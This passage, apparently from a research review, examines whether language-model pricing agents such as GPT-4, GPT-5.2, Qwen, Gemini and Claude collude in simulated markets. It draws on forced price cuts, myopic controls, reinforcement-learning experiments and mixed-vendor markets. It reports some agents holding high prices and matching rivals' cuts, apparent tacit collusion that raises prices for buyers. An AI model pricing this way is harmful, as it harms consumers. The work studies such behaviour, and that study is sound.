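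An agent can also be bad at responding to a competitor. GPT-4 could find the best price as a monopolist, but a test without a rival can't show whether a model tends to copy one. Tran and Yu used a different entry test, in which the rival always charges the monopoly price and the agent should find its most profitable reply, a price of 1.66. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b earned all of the available profit. Qwen3-32B earned 68 percent, and in many runs it just matched the rival's price. Two agents that do this would tend to keep whatever price they started from.

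Prices above the monopoly level are the clearest sign of error rather than collusion, because both sellers would earn more by charging less. Some of GPT-4's P1 runs ended above that level, as did one GPT-5.2 run in which both sellers settled at about 2.56 and earned 61 percent of the Nash profit. By the logit formula, either seller could have roughly quadrupled its profit for a round by cutting its price to about 1.79.

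### Forcing a seller to cut its price

To run the test, Tran and Yu pause a market and copy it, including the agents' histories, their notes and the random numbers the models will draw. In the copy, one seller lowers its price for a single round, either to its best price for that round or by 10 percent. Both versions then continue, and the researchers compare the rival's prices.

The reported response is how far a rival's next price falls for each unit of a price cut. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and one of them cuts to 1.63. If the rival then charges 1.63, its response is 1, and if it stays at 1.81, its response is 0. A seller that only maximises current profit would also lower its price, typically by 0.29 to 0.44 of the cut. A response counts as punishment only if it is larger than that and the cut is unprofitable for the seller that made it.

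Two further comparisons help to tell a strategy from a habit. In the first, the researchers tell the agent that future profit doesn't count. This "myopic" agent has no reason to punish, so any response it shares with the normal agent is probably a habit. In the second, they multiply all prices and costs by ten. The price index of every equilibrium, competitive or collusive, stays the same, but the index of an agent that keeps choosing a particular number changes.

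The test was also checked to make sure it can detect punishment. Qwen3-8B was told to hold the monopoly price and to answer any price cut with one round at the Nash price. It did so, with a response of 1.72, and the seller that cut its price lost 2.19 times one round's Nash profit.

Without such instructions, the six open models they tested with their own prompt looked quite different. Most had 40 runs of 100 rounds.

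| Model | Price index | Price index at ten times the prices | Profit relative to Nash | Response to a best-reply cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.02 | 1.87 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.86 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 0.50 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.96 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.51 |
| Phi-4 | 0.85 | −0.09 | 1.18 | 0.03 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.02 |
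| OLMo-2-13B | 0.26 | −0.19 | 0.78 | near 0 |

Most of these models would count as colluding if price were the only test. The evidence is strongest for Qwen3-32B, which priced near the monopoly level, earned good profits and had a response above the competitive baseline. But its myopic version priced almost as high, at 0.90, and responded almost as strongly, at 0.48. Its index also fell to 0.25 when the currency changed. The two models with the highest prices earned less than they would have under ordinary competition.

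Tran and Yu then rebuilt the agents of Fish and colleagues with newer models. With P1, gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b priced close to the Nash level, at 0.13 and 0.15. When a rival cut its price by 10 percent, neither responded with a clearly larger cut than a myopic competitor would make. The result for the myopic version of gpt-oss-20b is more damaging to the original argument, because its slope on the rival's last price in the price regression was 0.21, twice GPT-4's, even though this agent had no reason to punish anyone.

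### GPT-5.2, run by run

GPT-5.2 played eight runs of 100 rounds with P1 and high reasoning effort. Its price index averaged 1.23 over the second half of each run, which on its own would suggest that sellers charged more than a monopolist, but the individual runs had little in common.

| Run | Price index, rounds 51–100 | Profit relative to Nash | Where prices went |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.18 | still falling at round 100 |
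| 2 | 0.19 | 1.15 | low |
| 3 | 2.41 | 0.61 | steady, above the monopoly price |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.47 | steady, cartel-like |
| 5 | 0.23 | 1.18 | low |
| 6 | 1.68 | 1.29 | the two sellers far apart |
| 7 | 2.32 | 0.71 | still falling at round 100 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.50 | steady, cartel-like |

Prices opened high and came down slowly. Average profit was 1.14 times the Nash profit, which is not a statistically significant difference.

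The sellers did respond to price cuts, however. After a 10 percent cut, the rival's price fell by 1.01 for each unit of the cut, compared with 0.37 for a seller that maximises current profit, and stayed partly down for several rounds. The myopic version's price fell by 0.45 and returned to its old level almost at once. Cuts from the same run weren't independent, but the response was still at least 0.77 when each run was counted as one observation. The estimates of the cutter's gain were too noisy to show clearly whether cutting was profitable.

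The researchers forced six more price cuts in each of runs 4 and 8, the two that looked like cartels. The rival matched them in full, with responses of 0.99 and 1.01. The researchers then reset run 4 with the same prices, history and notes, and changed only the goal, so that future profit no longer counted. Over four cuts the average response dropped to 0.40, about what a myopic competitor would do. The notes still contained a rule to match cuts, but the model followed it fully only when future profit counted.

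This is better evidence of tacit collusion than the GPT-4 experiments provided, because those did not include a forced price cut. But it is narrow, since the researchers picked the two runs afterwards because of their prices, and the comparison with the myopic goal comes from one run. In run 3, one GPT-5.2 seller planned to match any price below 2.55 and later return to 2.56. That price cost both sellers money, so a rule for punishing cuts can occur together with a serious pricing mistake.

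### What training taught the agents

Tran and Yu also tested whether agents would learn to enforce high prices through reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model towards the answers that earned more. They worked mainly with Qwen3-0.6B, which before training earned 13 percent of the Nash profit and did not respond to its rival. The behaviour it learned depended on its training partner.

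An agent trained against a copy of itself learned to charge its cost plus 0.50, close to the Nash markup of 0.47, whatever its rival did. When the researchers multiplied prices by ten, it still added 0.50, although the Nash markup had risen to 4.73.

A second partner played tit-for-tat, charging whatever the agent had charged in the round before. Because this partner matched every cut, the agent learned to hold the monopoly price. The researchers then paired the trained agent with a copy of itself. Both charged 2.00, and each earned 1.50 times the Nash profit, about what a cartel would earn. Yet neither reacted when the other cut its price, and a 10 percent cut gained 0.39 of a round's Nash profit. The same thing happened in all three training runs. The pair held back from cuts that nobody would punish, a possibility that GPT-4's weak responses had already raised.

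The third partner, a cheater, charged the monopoly price in about half of all rounds and undercut it by 10 to 25 percent in the rest. It would stop undercutting for ten rounds only if the agent responded with a price war, setting a price at least 0.1 below both the Nash price and the cheater's own price. A price war would have earned the agent about 5 percent more than its best alternatives, but the agent did not learn to start one in any training run. It learned to match the cheater's cuts instead.

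When paired with a copy of itself, this agent also charged about 2.00 and earned 1.49 times the Nash profit. The pair's prices and profits were practically the same as those of the tit-for-tat pair. But each copy now matched a 10 percent price cut in full, and in the first training run the cut lost money.

The enforcement was weak. It appeared in only four of nine training runs, and in two of the others the copies undercut each other down to cost or below. When the copies charged 2.00, a small price cut still raised a seller's profit even though the rival matched it, because 2.00 was above the monopoly price and both sellers gained by lowering their prices slightly.

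The agents missed the price war because they rarely tried it. Each training run sampled it between 5 and 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to cheating. When the researchers forced the agents to use it in one of every ten responses, the agents in all four runs learned it, but only the copies from one run then punished a 10 percent cut from the price where they had settled. Too little exploration can therefore leave high prices unchallenged and also stop agents from discovering the punishments that would make those prices stable. These were small models with short training, so larger ones might learn more.

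Near-monopoly profits can arise without collusion, as they did in the paper's second market, where agents trade an asset and collusion means trading less aggressively. After training against itself, Qwen3-0.6B placed an order exactly equal to the asset's value each time. Two copies earned 1.15 times the Nash profit, matching what a cartel would make. But the model traded the same way when alone, and its rival did not respond at all to a forced deviation. In a market with half as much random trading, the same behavior looked far more competitive than Nash.

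### Would GPT-4's responses have deterred a cut?

Tran and Yu didn't test GPT-4. Fish and colleagues published P1 slopes of 0.103 on the rival's last price and 0.484 on the seller's own, which suggest that the seller responds too mildly to deter a rival from cutting its price. Neither paper includes this calculation, but the logit formula gives the profits in each round.

Suppose both sellers charge the monopoly price, 1.925 to three decimals. One cuts its price by 0.265, to 1.66, for one round and then returns to the monopoly price. The rival's next price falls by 0.103 × 0.265, or about 0.027, and each later shortfall is 0.484 times the one before.

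| Round | Cutter's price | Rival's price | Cutter's profit | Change from 33.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cut | 1.66 | 1.925 | 41.17 | +7.42 |
| 1 round later | 1.925 | 1.898 | 32.39 | −1.36 |
| 2 rounds later | 1.925 | 1.912 | 33.10 | −0.65 |
| 3 rounds later | 1.925 | 1.919 | 33.43 | −0.31 |
| All later rounds together | 1.925 | rising to 1.925 | | −0.30 |

The seller that cuts its price gains 7.42 and loses 2.62, so the cut is profitable. It would profit more if its own price recovered only gradually, because it would keep undercutting its rival for a few rounds. The cut would be unprofitable only if the slope on the rival's price were about 0.29 or higher, nearly three times the estimate. Under P2, sellers respond even less to a rival's price. If two P2 sellers charged their average price of 1.69, the best cut would gain a seller about 1.6 and lose it about 0.2 afterwards.

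GPT-4's slope of 0.103 is also only about a quarter of the 0.36 to 0.44 that a seller not trying to punish anyone would show at these prices. The slope is therefore as much evidence of slow price adjustment as of retaliation.

An average slope can hide a strong reaction. GPT-5.2's slope in the same regression was only 0.23, yet it matched forced 10 percent cuts in full. If the GPT-4 sellers had matched the cut to 1.66 for just one round, the cutter would have lost about 13.7, nearly twice what it gained. The regression averages over large and small price rises and cuts, and over runs that may have little in common, so an agent that ignores small changes but responds to deep cuts will have a small average slope. Runs with steady prices contribute almost nothing to the estimate, although a cartel might be working best in those runs. The published slopes therefore leave open whether GPT-4 sellers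 would have deterred a cut.

### Replies to the objection

Defenders of the collusion reading can point to the implantation trials, in which GPT-4 charged more after the researchers put a warning about price wars into its notes. This is evidence against the simplest form of anchoring, since an agent that only copied a number would not have reacted. But the trials measured how a seller's notes affect its own price, not how its rival would respond to a price cut. What agents write doesn't reliably predict retaliation either. Some of the open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16 percent of their responses but never retaliated, while GPT-5.2 mentioned them in 46 percent of its responses and did retaliate.

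Defenders can also repeat the argument of Keppo and colleagues that high prices hurt buyers whatever their cause. At the 2.56 that GPT-5.2 reached by mistake, about 82 buyers in 100 buy nothing, compared with 27 at the monopoly price, so incompetent sellers can hurt buyers more than a well-run cartel. Tran and Yu don't dispute the harm, but they argue that an enforced cartel needs a different remedy from prices that are high because agents misread the market. A better model, or a prompt with no ceiling in it, might correct a misreading, but neither would help much if rivals were ready to punish the first seller to cut its price.

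Tran and Yu acknowledge that forcing a price cut for one round could miss a strategy that punishes only large or lasting cuts. They also tested only one closed model, GPT-5.2, as a pricing agent. Their results are strong grounds for not inferring a cartel from high prices, but weak evidence that language models don't punish price cuts, especially since GPT-5.2, the only frontier model in the pricing tests, did punish them.

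### Measurements that separate the two readings

| Measurement | If the sellers enforce the price | If it is high for other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Force a cut at the price where the market has settled | The rival follows by more than a myopic competitor would, and the cut doesn't pay | The rival follows no more than a myopic competitor would |
| Repeat the cut with a goal that ignores the future | The extra response disappears | The response stays about the same |
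| Multiply all prices by ten, or change only the ceiling | The price index stays where it was | The index moves with the numbers in the prompt |
| Fix the rival at the monopoly price | The agent finds the profitable undercut | The agent misses it or copies the rival |
| Start the market at the Nash price | Prices may climb | Prices stay low, if high opening prices were the cause |

Whether a price cut is profitable is not enough by itself to identify collusion. In GPT-5.2's run 4, cuts lost about as much against the myopic rival as against the one that matched them, partly because the cutter's own later prices also changed. The size of the rival's response distinguished the two cases.

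The effect of the price ceiling is still largely untested. Fish and colleagues set it at the same multiple of the monopoly price throughout, so their main experiment can't show whether it mattered. Tran and Yu drew a new ceiling for each run, between 1.5 and 2.5 times the monopoly price, but their eight GPT-5.2 runs are too few and too varied to reveal a link.

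## The view that collusion breaks down when sellers differ

Most of the experiments so far used homogeneous markets, in which every seller runs the same model with the same set-up. Real competitors buy software from different vendors, give it different goals and feed it different data. Keppo and colleagues accept that matched language-model sellers collude, but argue that ordinary differences between firms weaken or end the collusion. The evidence partly supports this. Some mismatched sellers do charge less, often because one of them would price low against any competitor. Other mismatches leave prices about as high as before, and a few seem to raise them.

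### Pairs that differ in patience, data or size

Keppo and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in the logit duopoly. The prompt gave each agent a discount factor of either 0.95 (patient) or 0 (myopic). Each condition had 10 runs of up to 1,000 rounds. A run ended early if the two prices stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 consecutive rounds.

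The researchers first checked that the model could work out prices at all. They gave it the demand formula with unfamiliar numbers so that it couldn't recall a textbook answer. It came within 5 percent of the Nash price in 88 of 100 answers and within 5 percent of the monopoly price in 96 of 100. In a test with the formula hidden, a lone agent settled at 1.82 by round 224, within 1 percent of the best price for a single product.

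| Pair | Average price | Above the Nash price | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| One sees the rival's past prices, one doesn't | 1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| 32B model and 14B model, both patient | 1.78 | 21% | 458 |

The researchers chose patience and data because a simple model of two sellers singles them out. Each seller follows the grim trigger, but its rival notices a price cut only with probability ρ. Keeping to the high price is worthwhile for a seller when

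$$\delta \ge \frac{G}{G+\rho L}$$

where G is what it gains in the round of the cut and L is what it loses in every later round once both are back at the Nash price. For the best cut in the logit duopoly, G is 7.42 and L is 11.46. The threshold is the familiar 0.39 if the rival notices every cut, but it rises to 0.56 if the rival notices half of them and 0.87 if it notices one in ten. A myopic seller always cuts.

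The model predicts the direction of both effects correctly but doesn't explain the size of either. It implies that one myopic seller is enough to bring the price down to the Nash price of 1.47, but the pairs' price fell only to 1.62. The remaining 10 percent needn't be weakened collusion. Suppose the patient seller knows that its rival will always choose the most profitable price for the current round. By the logit formula, the patient seller would earn the most by charging about 1.64 in every round, and the rival's best response would be about 1.55. Both would earn more than at the Nash price, and their average price would be 8 percent above it, without either threatening the other. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient seller averaged 1.65 and the myopic one 1.60.

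The data result is odd in a different way, because the seller without price data could have noticed far more price cuts than the model requires. At a discount factor of 0.95, the monopoly price can survive in the model as long as the rival notices about one cut in 30. Demand in this market has no noise, so the seller could have detected cuts from its own sales. If it charges 1.60 and its rival drops from 1.60 to 1.55, those sales fall from 45 units to 41. But in the detailed run, this seller chose 1.60 in round 2, noting that it had no data to go on, and stayed there. The better-informed seller tried 1.65, got no response, and ended up at 1.55. A seller that holds its price and a rival that prices just below it account for most of the 7 percent.

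Keppo and colleagues didn't run a pair in which both sellers lacked price data, so they can't tell whether the price fell because the sellers differed or because one of them knew less. Knowing less may be enough to lower the price, since the price index fell by roughly half when Bichler and colleagues hid rivals' prices from both sellers in the same market.

Pairing models of different sizes hardly changed the price, though the sellers took more than twice as long to settle. Keppo and colleagues explain this by the larger model acting as a leader. In their detailed run, the 32B agent held its price at around 1.82 for the first 344 rounds and wrote 97 times about avoiding price wars, while the 14B agent experimented more and gradually moved towards that price. This is a weak test of whether different models can coordinate, because it is one run and the two models are closely related, both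 distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

The researchers also repeated the main comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, in five runs each. They treat the results as confirmation, because prices fell from 57 percent above the Nash price for two patient sellers to 36 percent above it with unequal patience and 42 percent with unequal data. But the patient sellers' average price was 2.31, far above the monopoly price of 1.92. Two sellers who each charge 2.31 earn about 24 a round, hardly more than the 22 they would earn under competition. Two who each charge 2.00, the average price in the pairs with unequal patience, earn about 33, which is almost the monopoly profit. Measured by profit, the mismatched GPT-5-mini sellers were closer to a successful cartel than the matched pair was.

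### Three, four and five sellers

Economists have long expected collusion to become harder as the number of sellers grows, since each has more customers to win by undercutting. Keppo and colleagues report that patient sellers priced 36 percent above the competitive level when there were three of them, 11 percent above when there were four, and 3 percent above when there were five. They conclude that the prediction holds for language models.

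These percentages all use 1.47 as the competitive (Nash) price, which is correct only for two sellers. Adding sellers lowers the Nash price and raises the monopoly price. *Faithful yet Collusive* gives these prices as 1.37 and 2.00 for three sellers, and the logit formula gives them for other numbers of sellers.

| Sellers | Nash price | Monopoly price | Price charged | Above 1.47 | Above the market's own Nash price | Price index |
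|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% | 0.26 |

With the right benchmarks, five sellers still charge at least 15 percent more than competition predicts. The true figure is higher, because the five-seller runs never settled, and for such runs the paper reports only the lowest price in round 1,000. The fall from three sellers to five is real, but three sellers did better than two, reaching the monopoly price exactly. (It is also a round number, 2.00, so some of that precision may be luck.)

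The sellers' notes suggest that larger groups did worse because their members had trouble predicting one another. In groups of three, sellers wrote about staying aligned at 2.00, whereas in groups of five they wrote about tracking everyone's prices and not being undercut. The test for a settled market also gets stricter as sellers are added, since each of the ten pairs among five sellers must keep their prices within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds. Impatience can't explain the result. Under the grim trigger, the discount factor needed to hold the monopoly price rises from 0.39 with two sellers to about 0.62 with five, and these agents had 0.95.

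*Faithful yet Collusive* tested nine language models in markets of two and three sellers. All three of its proprietary models, including GPT-5, kept prices above the Nash level in the three-seller markets.

### Four vendors in one market

Keppo and colleagues never paired models from different companies, although that is the difference most likely to arise when firms choose pricing tools. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) combined the cheapest models from four vendors (Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model), with reasoning set to the lowest level each vendor allowed. Four sellers competed in the logit market with a shortened version of the P1 prompt and a record of the last 20 rounds. Lee tested 11 compositions in September 2026, each in 20 runs of 200 rounds.

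The table gives the profit index over the last 50 rounds. For mixed markets, it also gives the index expected if mixing made no difference, which is the average of the same models' indexes in unmixed markets.

| Sellers | Profit index | Expected from matched markets | Difference | Average price | Runs that settled (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | | | 1.91 | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | | | 2.29 | 19 |
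| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | | | 1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | | | 2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | +0.16 | 2.08 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | +0.25 | 1.82 | 14 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | +0.06 | 2.06 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | −0.19 | 1.56 | 16 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | −0.36 | 1.55 | 3 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | −0.15 | 1.55 | 2 |
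| One of each | 0.02 | 0.40 | −0.38 | 1.41 | 5 |

Among matched sellers, results varied widely by model. Claude and Gemini sellers captured 79 and 72 percent of the extra profit available to a cartel, and DeepSeek sellers captured 24 percent. GPT sellers captured none, but they weren't competing. In 14 of 20 runs, their prices drifted to between 2.80 and 3.20, far above the monopoly price of 2.05, and buyers left. Their notes included a rule to stay near the other sellers' prices but no profit calculations, so prices followed whichever seller had moved last.

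Mixing different kinds of seller did not by itself significantly lower the index. Mixed markets averaged 0.31 and matched markets 0.40, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). The two clearest gains were in markets that included Gemini. The market with one seller of each kind scored far below expectation, and half of its runs ended near the Nash level.

Lee explains this pattern by where prices start and when sellers stop cutting them. Every Gemini seller opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude seller at exactly 2.50, in all 220 cases for each model. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds. In those rounds, a Gemini or Claude seller newly undercut by a rival lowered its own price in the next round about half the time. After round 30 it did so only about a fifth of the time, and prices tended to stay where they were. Prices started and settled higher with Gemini in the market. They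 started lower with Claude, and DeepSeek, which answered 63 percent of early undercuts with a cut of its own, pulled them down further before it stopped responding.

The account fits the data, but Lee arrived at it after seeing the results. A direct test would be to force Gemini to open at 2.50 and see whether its advantage disappears. The opening prices also look more like anchoring than offers to cooperate, since Claude's 2.50 is the midpoint of the 0 to 5 range the prompt allows. Four of the 20 all-Gemini runs settled at their opening price of 3.00. The sellers in those runs earned less than half the Nash profit, while describing a stable cooperative equilibrium in their notes.

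The individual mixing effects are also uncertain. On Lee's main statistical test, none of the seven remains significant after correcting for the number of markets tested, although the effect in the market with one of each model does on a secondary test. The Gemini and GPT market scored below expectation in the first batch of 10 runs and above it in the second, collected a day later.

Whether a market settled depended almost entirely on whether it included GPT. Markets without GPT settled in 102 of 120 runs, and markets with it in 11 of 100. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep Gemini's prices moving, because Gemini responded to each small GPT adjustment and GPT then adjusted again. These results may not generalize to OpenAI's other models, since GPT-5 nano is the company's cheapest and ran with minimal reasoning.

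### Why the seller that raises prices earns least

When sellers from different vendors settle at slightly different prices, the lower-priced one earns more. In the Gemini and DeepSeek market, Gemini sellers averaged 1.85 and DeepSeek sellers 1.79. By the logit formula, with 100 potential buyers, each Gemini seller serves about 20 and earns 16.7, while each DeepSeek seller serves 25 and earns 19.7. Every round, the six-cent difference shifts profit from a Gemini seller to a DeepSeek seller equal to about a quarter of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit.

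Simple arithmetic explains this near the monopoly price, but Gemini also lets it continue, seemingly because it has largely stopped responding to price cuts by then. Lee compares the outcome to the old economic idea of price leadership, in which one firm sets a high price, the others charge a little less, and the leader serves the remaining customers. The agents took on these roles without being told who should lead.

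Across the six two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. The gap between Claude and Gemini was small, and they tied in 14 of 20 runs. Lee writes that the same order appeared in the market with one of each model, but in his figures for that market Claude is slightly ahead of DeepSeek, at 0.16 to 0.12.

A seller that leads a market can earn the least in it and still benefit from leading. Gemini sellers scored 0.59 against DeepSeek, while DeepSeek sellers facing only each other scored 0.24. A firm using Gemini could have a smaller share than its rival and still be much better off than if everyone had followed prices down. Its customers would be worse off because they would pay the higher prices.

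Keppo and colleagues use "leader" differently, to describe a 32B agent that kept its price steady while the smaller agent searched. Once the smaller agent committed to a price between 1.80 and 1.85, the 32B agent cut its price to 1.75 and earned the larger profit, so in Lee's terms it finished as the follower. Whether leading is profitable therefore depends on whether the leader keeps the high price after others have joined it.

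### Sellers that receive different information

The same model can also behave differently depending on how a firm connects it to the market. Bichler and colleagues compared two kinds of agent built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The raw-history agent works much like the agent of Fish and colleagues: it sees its rival's past prices and names one price every round. The summary agent sees a summary of how each of its own prices has performed, but not its rival's prices, and gives a probability for each of 21 prices. The program then draws prices from those probabilities for 25 or 50 rounds before calling the model again, which saves most of the cost of the calls.

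The agents competed in a Bertrand market with identical products, where each unit costs the seller 0.10 and buyers pay up to 0.36. Two raw-history agents kept prices high in five runs of 300 rounds. Two summary agents quickly fell to the lowest prices on the grid and stayed there, in 10 runs of 2,000 rounds for each update interval. Buyers kept 15 percent of the gap between cost and their maximum price with the raw-history agents, and 95 percent with the summary agents. The summary agent that updated every 50 rounds had the same profit-oriented prompt as the raw-history agent, so the prompt's wording alone can't explain the difference.

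The researchers also paired a raw-history agent with an agent that read summaries and gave probabilities, but updated every round. When each seller could see the other's prices, both reached the top of the price range after about 45 rounds. In the last 100 rounds, the raw-history agent always charged 0.36. The other agent matched that price two thirds of the time. In the remaining third, it charged one step less and won every buyer, which brought its share of the profit to 66 percent overall. Total profit was 98 percent of the monopoly level.

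Hiding the raw-history agent's price from its rival lowered the average market price to 0.26, still well above cost. The rival inferred from its own sales that high prices were profitable and priced slightly below the raw-history agent. The raw-history agent occasionally undercut it to win back buyers, then returned to a high price. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern anchor-and-harvest. The less informed seller again earned more, with 71 percent of the profit.

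Each of these mixed markets is a single run, and the type of agent that earns more varies between them. In another pairing, a raw-history agent faced one that read summaries but named a single price. The summary reader took 86 percent of the profit when both could see each other's prices, and the raw-history agent took 75 percent when the summary reader couldn't see its rival's. Both times, the seller that usually priced lower took most of the profit. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and visible prices, the same pair shared the profit equally when reasoning was off, and the raw-history agent took 96 percent when it was on. The market also makes anchoring easy. The highest price buyers will pay is both the price ceiling and the monopoly price, so an agent that simply goes to the top of the range charges what a cartel would.

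With three sellers, the mixture had the opposite effect. Prices in markets that combined the two kinds of agent fell to between 0.112 and 0.118, about the competitive level. Three raw-history agents averaged 0.26 at the end of their run, and four stayed at the ceiling of 0.36 from round 74 onwards. The four-seller result counts against the idea that adding sellers is enough to bring down high prices, but it is a single run and therefore weak evidence compared with the ten four-seller runs by Keppo and colleagues.

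### Whether the difference itself lowers prices

If collusion depends on sellers being alike, prices in a mixed market should be lower than the average across the matched markets it combines. Keppo and colleagues compare the mixed market only with the highest-priced matched market. This is weaker evidence, because adding a seller that prices low will usually bring the average price down anyway.

Their patience experiment allows the stricter comparison. Two patient DeepSeek sellers charged 1.80 and two myopic ones charged 1.47, an average of 1.64. The mixed pair charged 1.62, so the mismatch itself lowered the price by only 0.02. For GPT-5-mini, the matched pairs averaged 1.68 and the mixed pair charged 2.00, so the mismatch raised the price by 0.32. The experiments on data and model size don't allow this comparison, because the first had no pair of uninformed sellers and the second had no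 pair of 14B models.

Evidence from markets where sellers compete in quantities also suggests that pairs can differ and still keep profits up. Lee reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) had models from OpenAI, xAI and Google compete in this way, and found about as much collusion between models from different companies as between copies of the same model.

The evidence fits this view better in markets with more sellers and more variety. Lee's market with one model from each vendor and the three-seller mixtures of Bichler and colleagues both ended near competitive prices, while several matched markets of the same size did not. With two sellers, one can set a high price and the other can do well by staying just below it. With three or four, several sellers may compete to be the one just below, and one that keeps cutting its price or never settles can lead the rest to do the same.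 This explanation is plausible, but nobody has varied the number of sellers and the number of different models separately with enough runs to test it.

A seller's habits seem to matter more than whether its rivals share them. Myopic sellers and sellers that keep responding to price cuts tend to push market prices down. A seller that starts with a high price and then stops reacting tends to keep them up, especially if a rival is willing to price slightly below it. Two firms could satisfy a rule requiring different vendors by choosing Gemini and Claude, the combination with the highest profits in Lee's study.

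None of these studies ran a forced-deviation test, so they can't establish that the matched sellers were enforcing a high price. Lee's figures are the closest evidence, and they suggest the sellers were not. By the later rounds, sellers in his most profitable markets answered a new undercut with a cut of their own about one time in five. If prices stayed high because sellers had stopped reacting to undercuts, the sellers would not need to be alike, which may be why mixing vendors so often failed to lower prices.

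## Language models compared with Q-learning pricing algorithms

Concern that self-learning software might collude predates language models and rests mainly on experiments with Q-learning. Q-learning programs can reach close to monopoly profits, but they need hundreds of thousands of rounds of training, and most of the price increase disappears when they compete against a seller they didn't train with. Language models can reach high prices within a few hundred rounds without any joint training, so they are the more likely way for an ordinary firm to end up charging high prices. For both kinds of seller, researchers disagree about whether the threat of punishment keeps prices high.

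### How a Q-learning program learns a price

A Q-learning program keeps a table with one row for each situation and one column for each price. In the experiments of Calvano and colleagues, the situation is the pair of prices from the last round. Each seller chooses from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43, just below the Nash price, and 1.97, just above the monopoly price, so the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the total discounted profit from charging that price in that situation and choosing well afterwards.

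After every round, the program updates one cell:

$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right]$$

Here s is the old situation, p the price charged, π the profit earned, s′ the new situation and δ the discount factor of 0.95. The learning rate α, 0.15 in the main experiment, sets how far one round can move the estimate. Suppose a cell holds 600, the round's profit is 33.75 and the highest value in the new row is 640. The new estimate is 33.75 + 0.95 × 640, or 641.75, and the cell moves 15% of the way there, to 606.26.

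Such a table can come to discourage price cuts, although nobody programs in a rule about retaliation. Always charging the monopoly price is worth 675 if the rival does the same. Cutting the price to 1.66 earns 41.17 immediately, plus the discounted value of the situation that follows. If the table values that situation at less than about 667, it rates the cut below keeping the monopoly price. One round of price war is enough to lower the situation's value that far.

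To learn these values, the program has to try prices that look bad. It starts by choosing at random and gradually does so less often. In the main experiment, it still chose at random two thirds of the time after 100,000 rounds, and 2 percent of the time after a million. This schedule gave each cell about 20 random visits on average.

### High profits after 850,000 rounds

Calvano and colleagues tested 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration rate, with 1,000 sessions for each. A session counted as finished when neither program's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 rounds. This took between 400,000 and several million rounds, with an average of 850,000 for learning and exploration rates in the middle of the tested range. A shop would need more than a year and a half to complete 850,000 rounds if it changed its price every minute, and about 2,300 years if it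 changed its price daily.

After training, the programs earned profits 70 to 90 percent of the way from the Nash level to the monopoly level. This fell to 16 percent when the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.35, too low to sustain the monopoly price. Rounding the Nash price up to the nearest available price would by itself give about 12 percent. Gains were also modest when the programs had no memory of past prices. The programs therefore priced roughly competitively when punishment could not work, which suggests that their high prices in other cases were not just a failure to learn.

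The best-known evidence comes from a forced-deviation test by Calvano and colleagues. Once the programs had settled, the researchers made one cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price too, and prices typically returned to their old level within five to seven rounds, according to the summary in *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022). Calvano and colleagues took this price war and recovery as proof that the programs had learned to punish price cuts.

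### Too little exploration

Abada and Lambin (2023) offered a simpler explanation, that the programs stop exploring before they have learned how profitable undercutting is. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) prove in *Learning to Charge More* that this can happen. Suppose every cell starts at zero, and both sellers happen to charge 1.80 again and again during the exploratory phase. The cells for 1.80 fill with positive numbers while the others stay at zero. When exploration ends, each program picks the highest number in its row, so it charges 1.80 forever. It never tries 1.60, which would have earned 36.3 in a round instead of 32.7.

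The same proof works for the competitive price, so where the sellers end up depends on chance during exploration. But the proof relies on both sellers choosing the same price in every exploratory round, which is extremely unlikely when exploration is long. It shows that sellers can get stuck at high prices by accident, but it doesn't show that this happened to programs that visited each cell about 20 times. Chica and colleagues also identify tables that would make the programs play grim trigger, so their theory allows for real punishment.

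Exploration also affects the prices that simpler learners reach. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) studies sellers that estimate demand from their own sales and ignore competitors' prices. If the sellers' exploration fades too quickly, prices can end up near the competitive level, near the collusive level or in between. If exploration continues at a steady rate, prices converge to the competitive level. A seller that takes competitors' prices into account earns more than one that ignores them, so firms have little reason to keep ignoring them in the hope of high prices.

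### Learning from prices not charged

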